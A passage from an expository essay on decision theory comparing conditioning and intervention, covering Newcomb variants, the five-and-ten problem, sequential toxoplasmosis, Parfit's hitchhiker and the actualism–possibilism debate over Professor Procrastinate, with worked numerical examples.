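compared with 0.18 if it does not intervene. Glymour and Meek's shared rule would therefore advise against smoking because of a correlation that exists only in the agent's beliefs.

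Stern's interventionist decision theory avoids this by averaging over causal hypotheses K, each consisting of a graph and its chances, with weights that do not depend on the choice:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × V(do(a), K)

Here V(do(a), K) is the expected utility of setting the action to a if K is true. In the example, the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whatever the agent does. A modeller gets the same result from the product formula by including K as a variable in the graph, because the do-operator then cuts any link from K to the action. The mistake is to treat do(a) as evidence about K.

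*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises two further objections to treating choices as interventions. First, a suitable intervention may not exist. If an agent's disposition fully determines its action, and the predictor errs only because it has imperfect access to that disposition, nothing outside the model affects the action. A robot could be in this position and would still have to decide. Second, the only interventions may be ones the agent doesn't control, so it has no reason to evaluate its choice as if they had produced it. For example, random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles could sometimes cause it to take one box, and these would count as interventions in the technical sense.

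The essay concludes that interventions are unnecessary. If the content of the opaque box is part of K, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under each hypothesis, even when the agent conditions on its action. This approach is essentially the older causal decision theory of Lewis and Skyrms.

The modeller must still know which facts the agent cannot influence to put them into K. Conditioning within a hypothesis also fails if the hypothesis rules the action out. With a perfect predictor, for example, "the box is full and I take both" has probability zero, so the agent can't condition on it.

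### Restricting the chances of choices

Stern has since looked for a way to save the shared rule. The problem in the smoking example arose because I = 1 had different chances under H1 and H2. If its chance were 0.5 under both, intervening would not be evidence for either, and the probability of cancer would stay at 0.5. Stern considers two conditions on genuine choice that would guarantee this. The agent could be certain of the chance that it will choose each option, or every option could have the same chance.

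Only equal chances also handle "exotic" choices, in which an agent already has evidence about the outcome. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* had extended Glymour and Meek's approach to such choices, but Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* presents a case where it fails. A burglar will rob one of 1,000 houses tonight, chosen at random, and will break down the door if necessary. An infallible crystal ball shows you that your door will be down tomorrow. If you don't kick it down yourself, the burglar is the likely explanation. If you do, the chance that he robs your house returns to 1 in 1,000. Conditioning on an intervention to kick therefore favours kicking down your own door, although this does nothing to stop the burglar.

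Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as an intervention too. You calculate as if something unrelated to you or the burglar had broken the door, which removes the reason to kick. Equal chances help to justify this. The vision makes kicking more likely, so you can't take it at face value if the choice has to remain genuine.

Stern concedes that the condition may be naive, since upbringing and character incline people towards some options. He says that anyone who rejects it on those grounds has the beginnings of a new argument against causal decision theory. Vassend (2022) defends that theory without relying on Newcomb problems in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*. He argues that it is sometimes clearly best to perform an act that will not influence the desired outcome, and that evidential decision theory cannot represent this.

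### Predicting the act one is choosing

We can talk about the chance of an agent's own choice only if the agent can assign that choice a probability. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's acts. Isaac Levi later defended a similar thesis, that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, an agent can't condition on an act it is deliberating about, or use its self-model to estimate the chance of a full box.

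Their main argument concerns betting. Suppose taking the bus to work is worth $5 more to a woman than walking, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she walks. If the ticket costs $60, she should buy it and walk, which leaves her $35 better off than taking the bus. She should do the same at any price below $95, however unlikely she was to walk before the offer. The price she will pay depends on the prize and her preferences, so it can't be used to measure her probability of walking. If probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability of walking. Spohn and Levi add that even if she had such a probability, it would not help her choose.

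Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. James Joyce replied in the same year that the betting argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. An offer that changes whether the woman walks is a poor measure of how likely she was to walk, but this doesn't show there was nothing to measure. Joyce thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so a free agent need not match them to earlier evidence about what it will do. In his view, such beliefs are part of how a decision causes the act, but they don't justify it.

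Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) went further and argued that it is rational to assign probabilities to options while choosing among them. Giving up these probabilities would also mean giving up others that depend on them. The woman's probability of arriving wet is an average over walking and taking the bus, so without a probability of walking she generally has no probability of arriving wet.

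Yang Liu and Huw Price argue that much of the dispute is about words. The thesis holds if a credence is a disposition to bet, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey held, but it fails under a simple extension of his model. They think Joyce accepts much the same thesis in other terms, since he also says that a deliberating agent need not follow the evidence about its own act. Stern quotes a passage in which Ramsey wrote that for the person deciding, "what we do affects only the probability of the future".

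Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that even certainty about what one will do need not prevent one from deciding whether to do it. She separates the question of whether I will act, which I answer with evidence, from whether to act, which I answer with reasons for acting. Suppose a close friend is sure that I will adopt a child, and I trust her judgement. I can be confident that I will adopt and still have to decide whether to, and my confidence should only grow as I come to see the reasons.

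Hieronymi argues that an outcome can be certain and still depend on a decision, or uncertain and independent of it, like an illness that has a 30% chance of developing whatever I do. Only this independence makes deciding pointless. Problems arise when what I expect to do differs from what I think I should do, most often with later acts. Her argument supports giving an agent a self-model that it can use while choosing, but it doesn't make conditional values well defined when the agent is certain of what it will do.

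### Actions with probability zero

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, suppose an agent gives probability p to taking one box. To value taking both, it needs

P(full | both) = P(full and both) / P(both) = 0.01(1 − p) / (1 − p)

This fraction is 0.01 for every p below 1, so taking both boxes has a conditional value of $11,000. If p is 1, the fraction is 0/0 and taking both has no conditional value. An agent certain that it will take one box therefore cannot use conditioning to check that this is the better choice. The value of do(both boxes) is still defined at p = 1, where it is $991,000.

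The value of taking both boxes when p is just below 1 depends on how that unlikely action would come about, even if the agent is equally confident of taking one box, so the agent can't simply use that value. If the agent might change its mind in a way the predictor usually foresees, taking both is worth $11,000. If it might take both only through a muscle spasm that nobody could foresee, the box is still 99% likely to be full, and taking both is worth $991,000.

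Applying the do-operator still requires P(e | s, a), the probability of each percept given the hidden state and the action. If the agent never takes a, this probability is also 0/0 when calculated from the joint distribution, so a causal model has to specify the mechanism that would produce percepts if the agent did take a. In Newcomb's problem the rules of the game fix the payoffs, but an agent that learns only from its own behaviour may have no basis for estimating this probability.

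Stern notes that Glymour and Meek's proposal can face the same difficulty. An agent that regards interventions as merely hypothetical and gives them probability zero is no longer conditioning in the ordinary sense, and the two theories no longer share a rule.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by logical proof can have this difficulty without using probabilities at all. The standard example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*. The agent is a program A, the world is a program U, and the agent knows the code of both. U pays 5 if A outputs 5, and 10 if A outputs 10. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form

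"If A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y."

If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

This looks safe, but in classical logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. Let S be the sentence "If A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0." The agent goes wrong as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find.
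2. The search then succeeds, since 5 is greater than 0, and the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S.
6. Given enough time to search, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

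The axioms can be sound, and S is true. The error is to use "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as the value of taking the $10, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take it. Adding probabilities alone doesn't fix this. An agent certain that it will take the $5 has no conditional value for taking the $10, and one that is almost certain may assume it would take the $10 only if something had gone badly wrong.

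One repair is a rule known as "playing chicken". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. The world's code shows that taking the $10 pays 10, so a proof of S would also give a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, making a proved sentence false. If the axioms are sound, S therefore has no proof. However, the agent must search for longer proofs about its own action than about payoffs, and it can never prove in advance what it will do. If its axioms are unsound, it may prove that it won't take a terrible action and then take it because of that proof.

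Another repair is for the agent to explore by taking each action at random with some small probability, so that every action has a conditional value. Taking the $5 by accident 1% of the time costs only 5 cents on average, but the same policy would be unacceptable if one of the actions were fatal. Exploration can also give an action the wrong value. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that normally takes one box and takes both only through unforeseeable exploration will find that taking both pays about $991,000, as in the case of the muscle spasm.

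The modeller can instead write the world as a function of whatever program fills the agent's place, then run it with a program that always takes the $10 and again with one that always takes the $5. This is the do-operator applied to the agent's output. It gives values of 10 and 5, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything about itself. But the modeller has to mark where the agent appears in the world. A copy inside a predictor stays the same unless the modeller replaces it too. The method can also prevent cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each program can read the other's code. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. Every program the agent substitutes for itself makes a fixed move, so the opponent defects against all of them, and the agent concludes that it should defect.

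## Choosing between the next action and the whole policy

Most of the problems so far involve a single decision. An agent that acts many times must also decide how much of its future behaviour to include in each calculation. It could condition on its next action alone or on its whole policy, and it could likewise intervene on either. Everitt and colleagues found that the two ways of conditioning differ but the two ways of intervening are equivalent. The second result assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to the policy behind them.

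### Three recursive values

The agent acts for m steps. Write hᵢ for the history before step i, when the agent takes action aᵢ and receives percept eᵢ. In the agent's causal graph, the hidden state s has arrows to every action and every percept, and each action and percept has arrows to everything that comes after it. The joint probability is therefore

P(s, a₁, e₁, …, aₘ, eₘ) = P(s) × ∏ P(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) × P(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ), with i running from 1 to m

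The factors P(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) make up the agent's self-model, which gives the probability of each of its actions if the hidden state is s. The agent adopts a deterministic policy π, but its self-model still gives every action some probability. P is the agent's belief about itself and the world, and it may differ from the process that produces its actions.

Let F be the event that all the agent's later actions, up to step m, agree with π. The three values of taking action a after history h and then following π are:

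Condition on the next action: V_act(h, a; π) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V_act(hae; π)]

Condition on the whole policy: V_pol(h, a; π) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, F) × [u(e) + V_pol(hae; π)]

Set the next action: V_do(h, a; π) = Σₑ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V_do(hae; π)]

The other symbols keep their earlier meanings, and every value is zero after step m. The formulas differ only in the probability of the next percept. Everitt and colleagues describe the two kinds of conditioning as updating on "what I do next" and on "the kind of agent I am". The two are the same at the last decision because no later actions remain.

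Splitting each probability by the hidden state makes the differences explicit:

P(e | h, a) = Σₛ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a)

P(e | h, a, F) = Σₛ P(s | h, a, F) × P(e | s, h, a, F)

P(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

Whichever value it uses, the agent adopts a *time-consistent* policy, one that prescribes the best action at every history, given that the agent will keep following the policy. It can find such a policy by working backwards from the last step.

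### Seeing the doctor

The two ways of conditioning give different results in a sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem. As before, half the population is infected, 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy would pet a kitten, petting has a utility of 1, and the illness has a utility of −10. The agent now first decides whether to see a doctor, who prevents the illness for a fee that lowers utility by 4. Without the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. Infected and healthy agents are equally likely to see the doctor, so this choice carries no information about infection.

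An agent that has skipped the doctor and met a kitten has a 1/6 chance of being infected. Conditioning on petting the kitten raises this to 4/9, and conditioning on not petting lowers it to 1/21. Petting is then worth −3.44 and not petting −0.48, so neither kind of conditioning agent would pet the kitten.

An agent that conditions only on its next action doesn't use this fact as evidence when it decides about the doctor. If it skips the doctor, it has a 40% chance of falling ill at once and a 60% chance of meeting a kitten:

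0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) = −4.29

Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so it goes.

An agent that conditions on its whole policy also takes into account that it will not pet a kitten. Three courses of events agree with the policy "skip the doctor, then don't pet":

- The agent is infected, meets a kitten and doesn't pet it: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01
- The agent is infected and falls ill at once: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10
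- The agent is healthy, meets a kitten and doesn't pet it: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.20

The second factor in each product is the chance of skipping the doctor. The products sum to 0.31, of which 0.11 comes from cases where the agent is infected. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth −10 × 0.11 / 0.31 = −3.55, which is better than −4, so this agent stays at home.

An agent that sets only its next action still puts its chance of infection at 1/6 when it considers petting the kitten. Petting is then worth −0.67 and not petting −1.67, so the agent would pet the kitten. Skipping the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.67) = −4.40, so the agent sees the doctor.

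| Method | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the next action | −4.29 | −4 | See the doctor |
| Condition on the whole policy | −3.55 | −4 | Skip the doctor |
| Set the next action | −4.40 | −4 | See the doctor |

The policy-conditioning result depends, oddly, on a choice with no consequences. Every agent in the model acts twice, so one that falls ill at once must still answer yes or no. The self-model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, which is the last factor for that agent. If the self-model instead gave a probability of 0.9 to the answer that π prescribes, skipping the doctor would be worth −4.87 and the agent would go.

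This happens because F covers only the actions an agent actually takes. Everitt and colleagues describe the agent as learning that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, but most infected agents in the model never meet a kitten, and their idle answers count as evidence instead. Conditioning on the decision rule for kittens would match the description better. If 20% of the infected and 80% of the healthy have the rule of not petting a kitten if they meet one, then an agent with that rule has a 20% chance of infection. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, and idle answers make no difference.

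Conditioning on future actions also seems to invite wishful planning. Everitt and colleagues consider whether an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something out of character if it rains. They answer that most such plans are not time-consistent, because the strange action would usually not be the best one once it rained. But this answer doesn't cover choices that don't matter. If an agent falls ill at once, suppose it sits still with probability 0.9 and taps its foot with probability 0.1. Skipping the doctor is worth −4.87 if the agent plans to sit still when ill, and −1.30 if it plans to tap its foot. Both plans are time-consistent, so the agent can persuade itself to skip the doctor by planning to tap its foot.

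### Newcomb's problem with a contract

In another sequential problem, an agent can sign a contract before it faces Newcomb's problem. The contract costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the predictor always puts $1 million in the opaque box for an agent that has signed. For an agent that hasn't signed, the opaque box starts with an even chance of being full, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

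| Policy | Condition on the next action | Condition on the whole policy | Set the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both conditioning agents would take one box anyway, so they don't need a contract. Without a contract, the causal agent would take both boxes, an option it values at $501,000. With the contract, taking the extra $1,000 would cost it $2,000, so it takes one box and ends up with $700,000. It pays $300,000 to commit itself to a choice the conditioning agents make without paying. If the predictor had made its forecast before the agent could sign, the causal agent would refuse the contract because signing could not affect the forecast.

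The $501,000 figure assumes an even chance that the box is full. If the agent assigns probability q to the box being full, refusing the contract and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the agent signs only if q is below 0.699. An agent that knows it would take both boxes should set q to 1%, and would pay up to $989,000 for the contract. An agent that wrongly expects to take one box would set q to 99% and refuse the contract, expecting $991,000. It would then take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000. An inaccurate self-model did no harm in the original problem, but here it can cost the agent most of a million dollars.

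In a third problem, the agent can look into the opaque box for free before it chooses. As in Transparent Newcomb, either conditioning agent would take both boxes after seeing the contents. The agent that conditions on its next action values looking and then taking both boxes at $501,000, while the agent that conditions on its whole policy values it at $11,000. Both agents value not looking and taking one box at $990,000, so they refuse to look. The first would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and the second up to $979,000.

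An agent that conditions on its whole policy would also assign a value of $990,000 to looking and then taking one box whatever it saw. But this policy is not time-consistent, because the agent would change its mind if it saw the million.

Everitt and colleagues implemented all three methods and compared their decisions:

| Problem | Condition on the next action | Condition on the whole policy | Set the next action |
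|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a look | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

The two conditioning methods differ only in the last row, and that difference depends on the idle choice, so the table is weak evidence about which method is better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a theory of agents that learn to predict themselves along with their surroundings, conditions on the next action. It argues for this over interventions because conditioning allows new forms of cooperation between similar agents and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional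 probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The paper leaves out conditioning on the whole policy because it is hard to formalise in a sequential setting.

### What belongs in the hidden state

Conditioning on the next action and setting it differ only in the resulting probability of the hidden state s. The causal value therefore depends on which uncertain facts the modeller includes in s and which they treat as chance events in the percepts.

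The one-step toxoplasmosis problem is a simple illustration. In the usual model, s is infected or healthy. A second model has only one hidden state. In it, the agent pets with probability 0.5, and the percept includes illness with probability 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after abstaining. Every combination of action and percept has the same probability in both models:

| Observed combination | Infection in the hidden state | A single hidden state |
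|---|---|---|
| Pets and is ill | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Pets and is well | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Abstains and is ill | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Abstains and is well | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Value of do(pet) | −4 | −7 |
| Value of do(abstain) | −5 | −2 |

The causal agent pets the kitten in the first model and abstains in the second. Switching to the second model also makes it take one box in Newcomb's problem, where the content of the opaque box becomes a chance event that follows the choice.

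Everitt and colleagues prove that this transformation never affects the two conditioning values, which depend only on the probabilities of actions and percepts. With a single hidden state, setting the next action and conditioning on it always give the same value. Conditioning on the whole policy can still give a different value, because a later action can be evidence about an earlier percept.

They leave it to the modeller to decide what goes into the hidden state, and they consider it an open question what general principle should guide that decision. The decision is not arbitrary, though, because the two models predict different experimental results. If someone assigned people at random to pet kittens or keep away from them, the first model predicts illness in half of each group, while the second predicts it in 80% of those who pet and 20% of those who don't. If nobody can run the experiment,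 the modeller has to rely on other knowledge, such as the order of events. For example, a parasite present before the kitten arrived can't be an effect of petting it.

Where the modeller puts an uncertain fact affects the causal value only if the fact is correlated with the agent's action, given the history and the rest of the hidden state. Without that correlation, the agent learns nothing about the fact from its action. The modeller can therefore concentrate on facts that are already settled when the agent acts and that the agent's self-model links to its action.

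### Why setting later actions adds nothing

Everitt and colleagues prove in their Proposition 7 that an agent gets the same prediction of the next percept whether it sets only its next action or all its remaining ones. With conditioning, the prediction differs depending on whether the agent conditions only on its next action or on later ones too.

Let do(all) mean setting every action from step t to step m to whatever π prescribes at that point. Everitt and colleagues call this an intervention on the policy, but their graph has no variable for the policy. It is really a series of action interventions. The proposition states that, for every history h before step t and every next percept eₜ,

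P(eₜ | h, do(all)) = P(eₜ | h, do(π(h)))

The proof has five steps.

1. The agent hasn't yet seen the percepts after eₜ, so the probability of eₜ is a sum over everything they might be:

   P(eₜ | h, do(all)) = Σ P(eₜ, eₜ₊₁, …, eₘ | h, do(all)), summing over eₜ₊₁ to eₘ

2. Split this sum by the hidden state. Actions that someone sets from outside are no evidence about s, so its probability remains P(s | h).

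3. Apply the product formula. The do-operator strikes out the factor for each action it sets, leaving only the factors for the percepts:

   Σₛ P(s | h) × Σ ∏ P(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, π(hᵢ)), with i running from t to m

4. Sum over the last percept, eₘ. It appears in only one factor, P(eₘ | s, hₘ, π(hₘ)), and the probabilities of all the values it could take add up to 1, so the factor disappears. Now eₘ₋₁ appears in only one factor, which disappears for the same reason. Continue back to eₜ₊₁.

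5. What remains is Σₛ P(s | h) × P(eₜ | s, h, π(h)). This is the formula for P(eₜ | h, do(π(h))).

The argument fails for conditioning because conditioning keeps the factors for the actions. At step 4, the percept eₘ₋₁ would also appear in P(aₘ | s, hₘ), since the agent's action may depend on what it has seen. The sum over eₘ₋₁ would no longer be 1. In the doctor problem, these extra factors are the final 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three products. Without them, the chance of falling ill at once after skipping the doctor is 40%, whatever the agent plans to do about kittens.

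The proof makes two assumptions about the percepts. The first is that no percept depends on a later action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls such an environment "chronological", meaning that if two sequences of actions are the same up to step t, they give the same probabilities for all percepts up to step t. The second is that each percept depends only on the hidden state, the history and the current action, so its probability P(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ) is the same whatever rule produced aᵢ and whatever that rule would have prescribed after some other history.

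### When an action becomes part of the history

Proposition 7 is about predicting the next percept, so it doesn't imply that V_do is the expected utility of a single intervention on all the remaining actions. At each new step of the recursion, the action set in the previous step becomes part of the history, and P(s | h) conditions on it as ordinary evidence.

To see the effect, take the one-step toxoplasmosis problem and delay the illness by a step. The agent pets the kitten or abstains, receives 1 or 0, and only then finds out whether it is ill. When V_do reaches the second step, the history contains the choice about the kitten. An agent that petted has an 80% chance of infection, and one that abstained has a 20% chance:

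V_do(pet) = 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7

V_do(abstain) = 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2

Conditioning gave these same values in the one-step problem. Delaying the illness makes the supposedly causal agent avoid the kitten, although petting it still has no effect on infection.

Computing the whole value under one joint intervention avoids this:

V_joint(h; π) = Σₛ P(s | h) × Σ [∏ P(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, π(hᵢ))] × [u(eₜ) + … + u(eₘ)]

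The inner sum runs over all percepts from step t to step m, and the product runs over the same steps. The agent's belief about s starts at P(s | h) and changes only through the percepts. Petting is worth 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4 and abstaining is worth −5, as in the one-step problem. In the doctor problem, V_do and V_joint both give −4.40 for skipping the doctor and petting the kitten, because the first action carries no information about infection.

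The literature does not always distinguish the two values. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the causal method as updating beliefs on percepts but not on actions, which fits V_joint. But for details it refers readers to Everitt and colleagues, who treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state. A modeller who wants a causal value for a sequence of actions should therefore specify whether the agent will learn from its own actions after taking them.

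### A driver who reads the policy

The assumption that the world responds only to actions fails in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is stranded in the desert, and a driver could take it to town. Reaching town is worth 10 to the agent. The driver can read the agent's policy, and rescues the agent only if it would pay 1 on reaching town. The agent waits by the road, and its first percept shows whether the driver has stopped. If the agent gets to town, it pays or refuses.

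Setting the policy changes what the driver reads. With a variable D̃ for the agent's decision rule, as in the graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, the values are

E[U | do(D̃ = pay)] = 10 − 1 = 9

E[U | do(D̃ = refuse)] = 0

Setting the actions leaves the rule that normally produces them as it was. The driver reads that rule, so the chance of rescue is some number r whichever action the agent sets:

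E[U | do(pay in town)] = r × (10 − 1) = 9r

E[U | do(refuse in town)] = r × 10 = 10r

The value of paying is 9 higher than that of refusing when the agent sets its policy, but r lower when it sets its actions. If the agent knows that it chooses by setting actions, it can work out that it would refuse and that r is therefore 0. Both actions then have a value of 0, and the agent stays in the desert.

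Proposition 7 is still true of the action interventions. Setting the payment in advance doesn't change the chance of rescue. But the conclusion that there is only one kind of causal value fails, because it assumes that the policy can affect percepts only through the actions it produces, and here there is also an arrow from the policy to the driver's decision.

Adding the policy to the hidden state doesn't solve the problem. Let s be "would pay" or "would refuse". The model allows the driver's decision to depend on s. But the do-operator cuts the arrow from s to the payment and leaves the probability of s unchanged, so r is P(would pay), and the values are again 9r and 10r. To solve it, the modeller has to make the policy a variable that the intervention sets.

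The result can hold even if the driver sometimes misreads the policy. If the driver reads it correctly with probability k, a policy of paying is worth 9k and a policy of refusing is worth 10 × (1 − k), so paying is better when k is above 10/19, or about 53%. With a driver who is right 90% of the time, paying is worth 8.1 and refusing is worth 1. Everitt and colleagues point out that people often make such predictions with better-than-chance accuracy, as when an employer judges whether an employee is trustworthy. They add that an AI system may be easier to predict because others may have access to its source code.

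All three recursive values recommend refusing. Once the agent is in town, paying costs 1 and refusing is free, and neither choice can be evidence about a rescue that has already happened. So a time-consistent policy must refuse, even if the agent conditions on its whole policy. As in Transparent Newcomb, the agent does better only if it chooses its rule without taking its observations as given, and then sticks to that rule.

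Some environments depend on the policy in more elaborate ways. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates the agent after each action. It gives a reward of +1 if the agent would have acted the same way had all its earlier rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. Suppose one policy always presses the left button. A second policy presses left on its first turn, and afterwards presses left if it has received a nonzero reward and right otherwise. Both press left on each of the first two turns. The first policy earns 1 + 1 = 2, but the second earns 1 − 1 = 0, because it would have pressed right on the second turn if its first reward had been zero.

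The value of do(left, left) therefore depends on the policy that the simulation runs, and setting the two button presses does not change that policy. Modellers can test for this problem by looking for two policies that take the same actions after the same percepts but give a later percept different probabilities. If such policies exist, setting the actions leaves out an effect of the policy.

A modeller can also intervene on a cause of the policy. Sjölander adds a variable for the decision theory that an agent follows, and measures a theory's performance by setting this variable for everyone in a population, as an education programme might. The measure counts every effect of following the theory, including effects on those who predict or respond to its followers. But a theory can score well even if some acts it recommends don't have the best effects once others have responded. Similarly,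 a policy of paying the driver is worth 9, although paying once in town gains nothing and loses 1.

Agents that learn the values of actions from experience have the same difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that when the environment can depend directly on the policy, such a learner can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy. Paying the driver is not ratifiable, since an agent known to pay would do better by 1 if it refused on arrival. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, instead of only learning the values of actions in an environment that the learner treats as fixed.

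## Valuing an option one may not follow through

The value V(h, a; π) of a present action depends on the continuation π, the agent's assumed later behaviour. If the agent may abandon its plans, π could describe either what it would actually do later or the best it could do. Moral philosophers debate this choice as actualism versus possibilism. Economists and decision theorists face it in dynamic choice problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that in these problems a series of choices serves someone badly even though each choice seems well suited to their concerns.

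### Professor Procrastinate

In the standard case, a professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and nobody will review the book, which is the worst outcome. Chung (2019) retells the case this way in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*. Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) published the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known version in 1986.

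Let accepting and writing be worth 10, accepting and not writing 0, and declining 5. If the professor accepts, the chance that he writes is 0.1. Accepting then has two values:

Predict the later decision: E[U | do(accept)] = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Set the whole plan: E[U | do(accept, write)] = 10

Declining is worth 5 in both cases, so he should decline on the first calculation and accept on the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree that he could accept and then write, and still disagree about whether this counts as an option for him when he answers the invitation.

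### Actualism and possibilism

Actualists hold that an agent ought to choose the act that would turn out best given what the agent would do afterwards. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts it can perform over the rest of its life. Both usually assume there is a fact about what the professor would do, which makes his chance of writing 0 instead of 0.1, but this doesn't change the verdict of either view.

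The main objection to possibilism is that it can recommend an act that ends in disaster. Suppose an unwritten review would be worth −100 instead of 0. Accepting still has a value of 10 if we set the whole plan, but its value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89 if we predict the later decision. Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply that the professor's unconditional obligation is to accept and write, but that he may also have a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write. This reply allows for the sensible answer, which is to decline, but he still has to know which obligation to act on today, and the conditional one depends on the prediction that possibilism was meant to leave out.

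A friend who knew the professor would also advise him to decline. Fred Feldman answers that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. This explains why an adviser might recommend the wrong act, but it helps less when an agent calculates values to guide its own choice.

Actualism has the opposite problem, since it excuses foreseeable failings. The professor escapes a duty to accept merely because he tends to procrastinate. In a harsher example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. He could refrain on both days, yet actualism implies that he should kill one person today. Actualists reply that ignoring what he would do is worse, and in this example it would lead to nine more deaths.

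Jackson and Pargetter accept part of each view. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate evaluating options from choosing which set of options to compare. The professor ought to decline if the options are "accept" and "decline", but he ought to accept and write if the options are whole courses of action. He can't do both, but they reply, in a passage also quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted, so if he did accept and write it, he would have had no obligation to decline.

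This view implies that the professor ought to accept and write, although he ought not to accept, so Jackson and Pargetter reject the principle that anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. Critics also object that the view doesn't settle which obligation takes priority. In the numerical example, 1 and 10 are correct answers to different questions, but the professor still has to decide how to reply to the invitation.

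### Stakes and probabilities

Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, replace the fact about what an agent would do with a probability. They argue that a free act can't be settled in advance, so there is only a chance that the agent will perform it. The agent ought to choose the present act with the highest expected value. If the best outcome is worth B, the safe option S and the worst outcome W, starting the risky plan is better when the chance p of finishing it satisfies

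p > (S − W) / (B − W)

For the professor this threshold is 5/10, so he should accept if he is more than 50% likely to write.

Cohen and Timmerman describe a doctor who can give a patient two injections. Both together cure him, but the first alone harms him. They think our intuitions favour actualism when stopping halfway would be far worse than doing nothing, and possibilism when doing nothing is nearly as bad as stopping halfway. To use invented numbers, if a cure is worth 10, the first injection alone is worth −1,000, and the doctor has a 10% chance of following the first injection with the second, then starting is worth −899. She should not start if doing nothing is worth 9, but she should if the patient will otherwise die tomorrow and doing nothing is worth −990.

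An agent can use this calculation without accepting the theory of free will behind it, because it will usually be uncertain about what it will do later anyway. But the worry about excuses remains, because the professor with a 10% chance of writing the review still gets out of it by being unreliable.

### What the agent controls now

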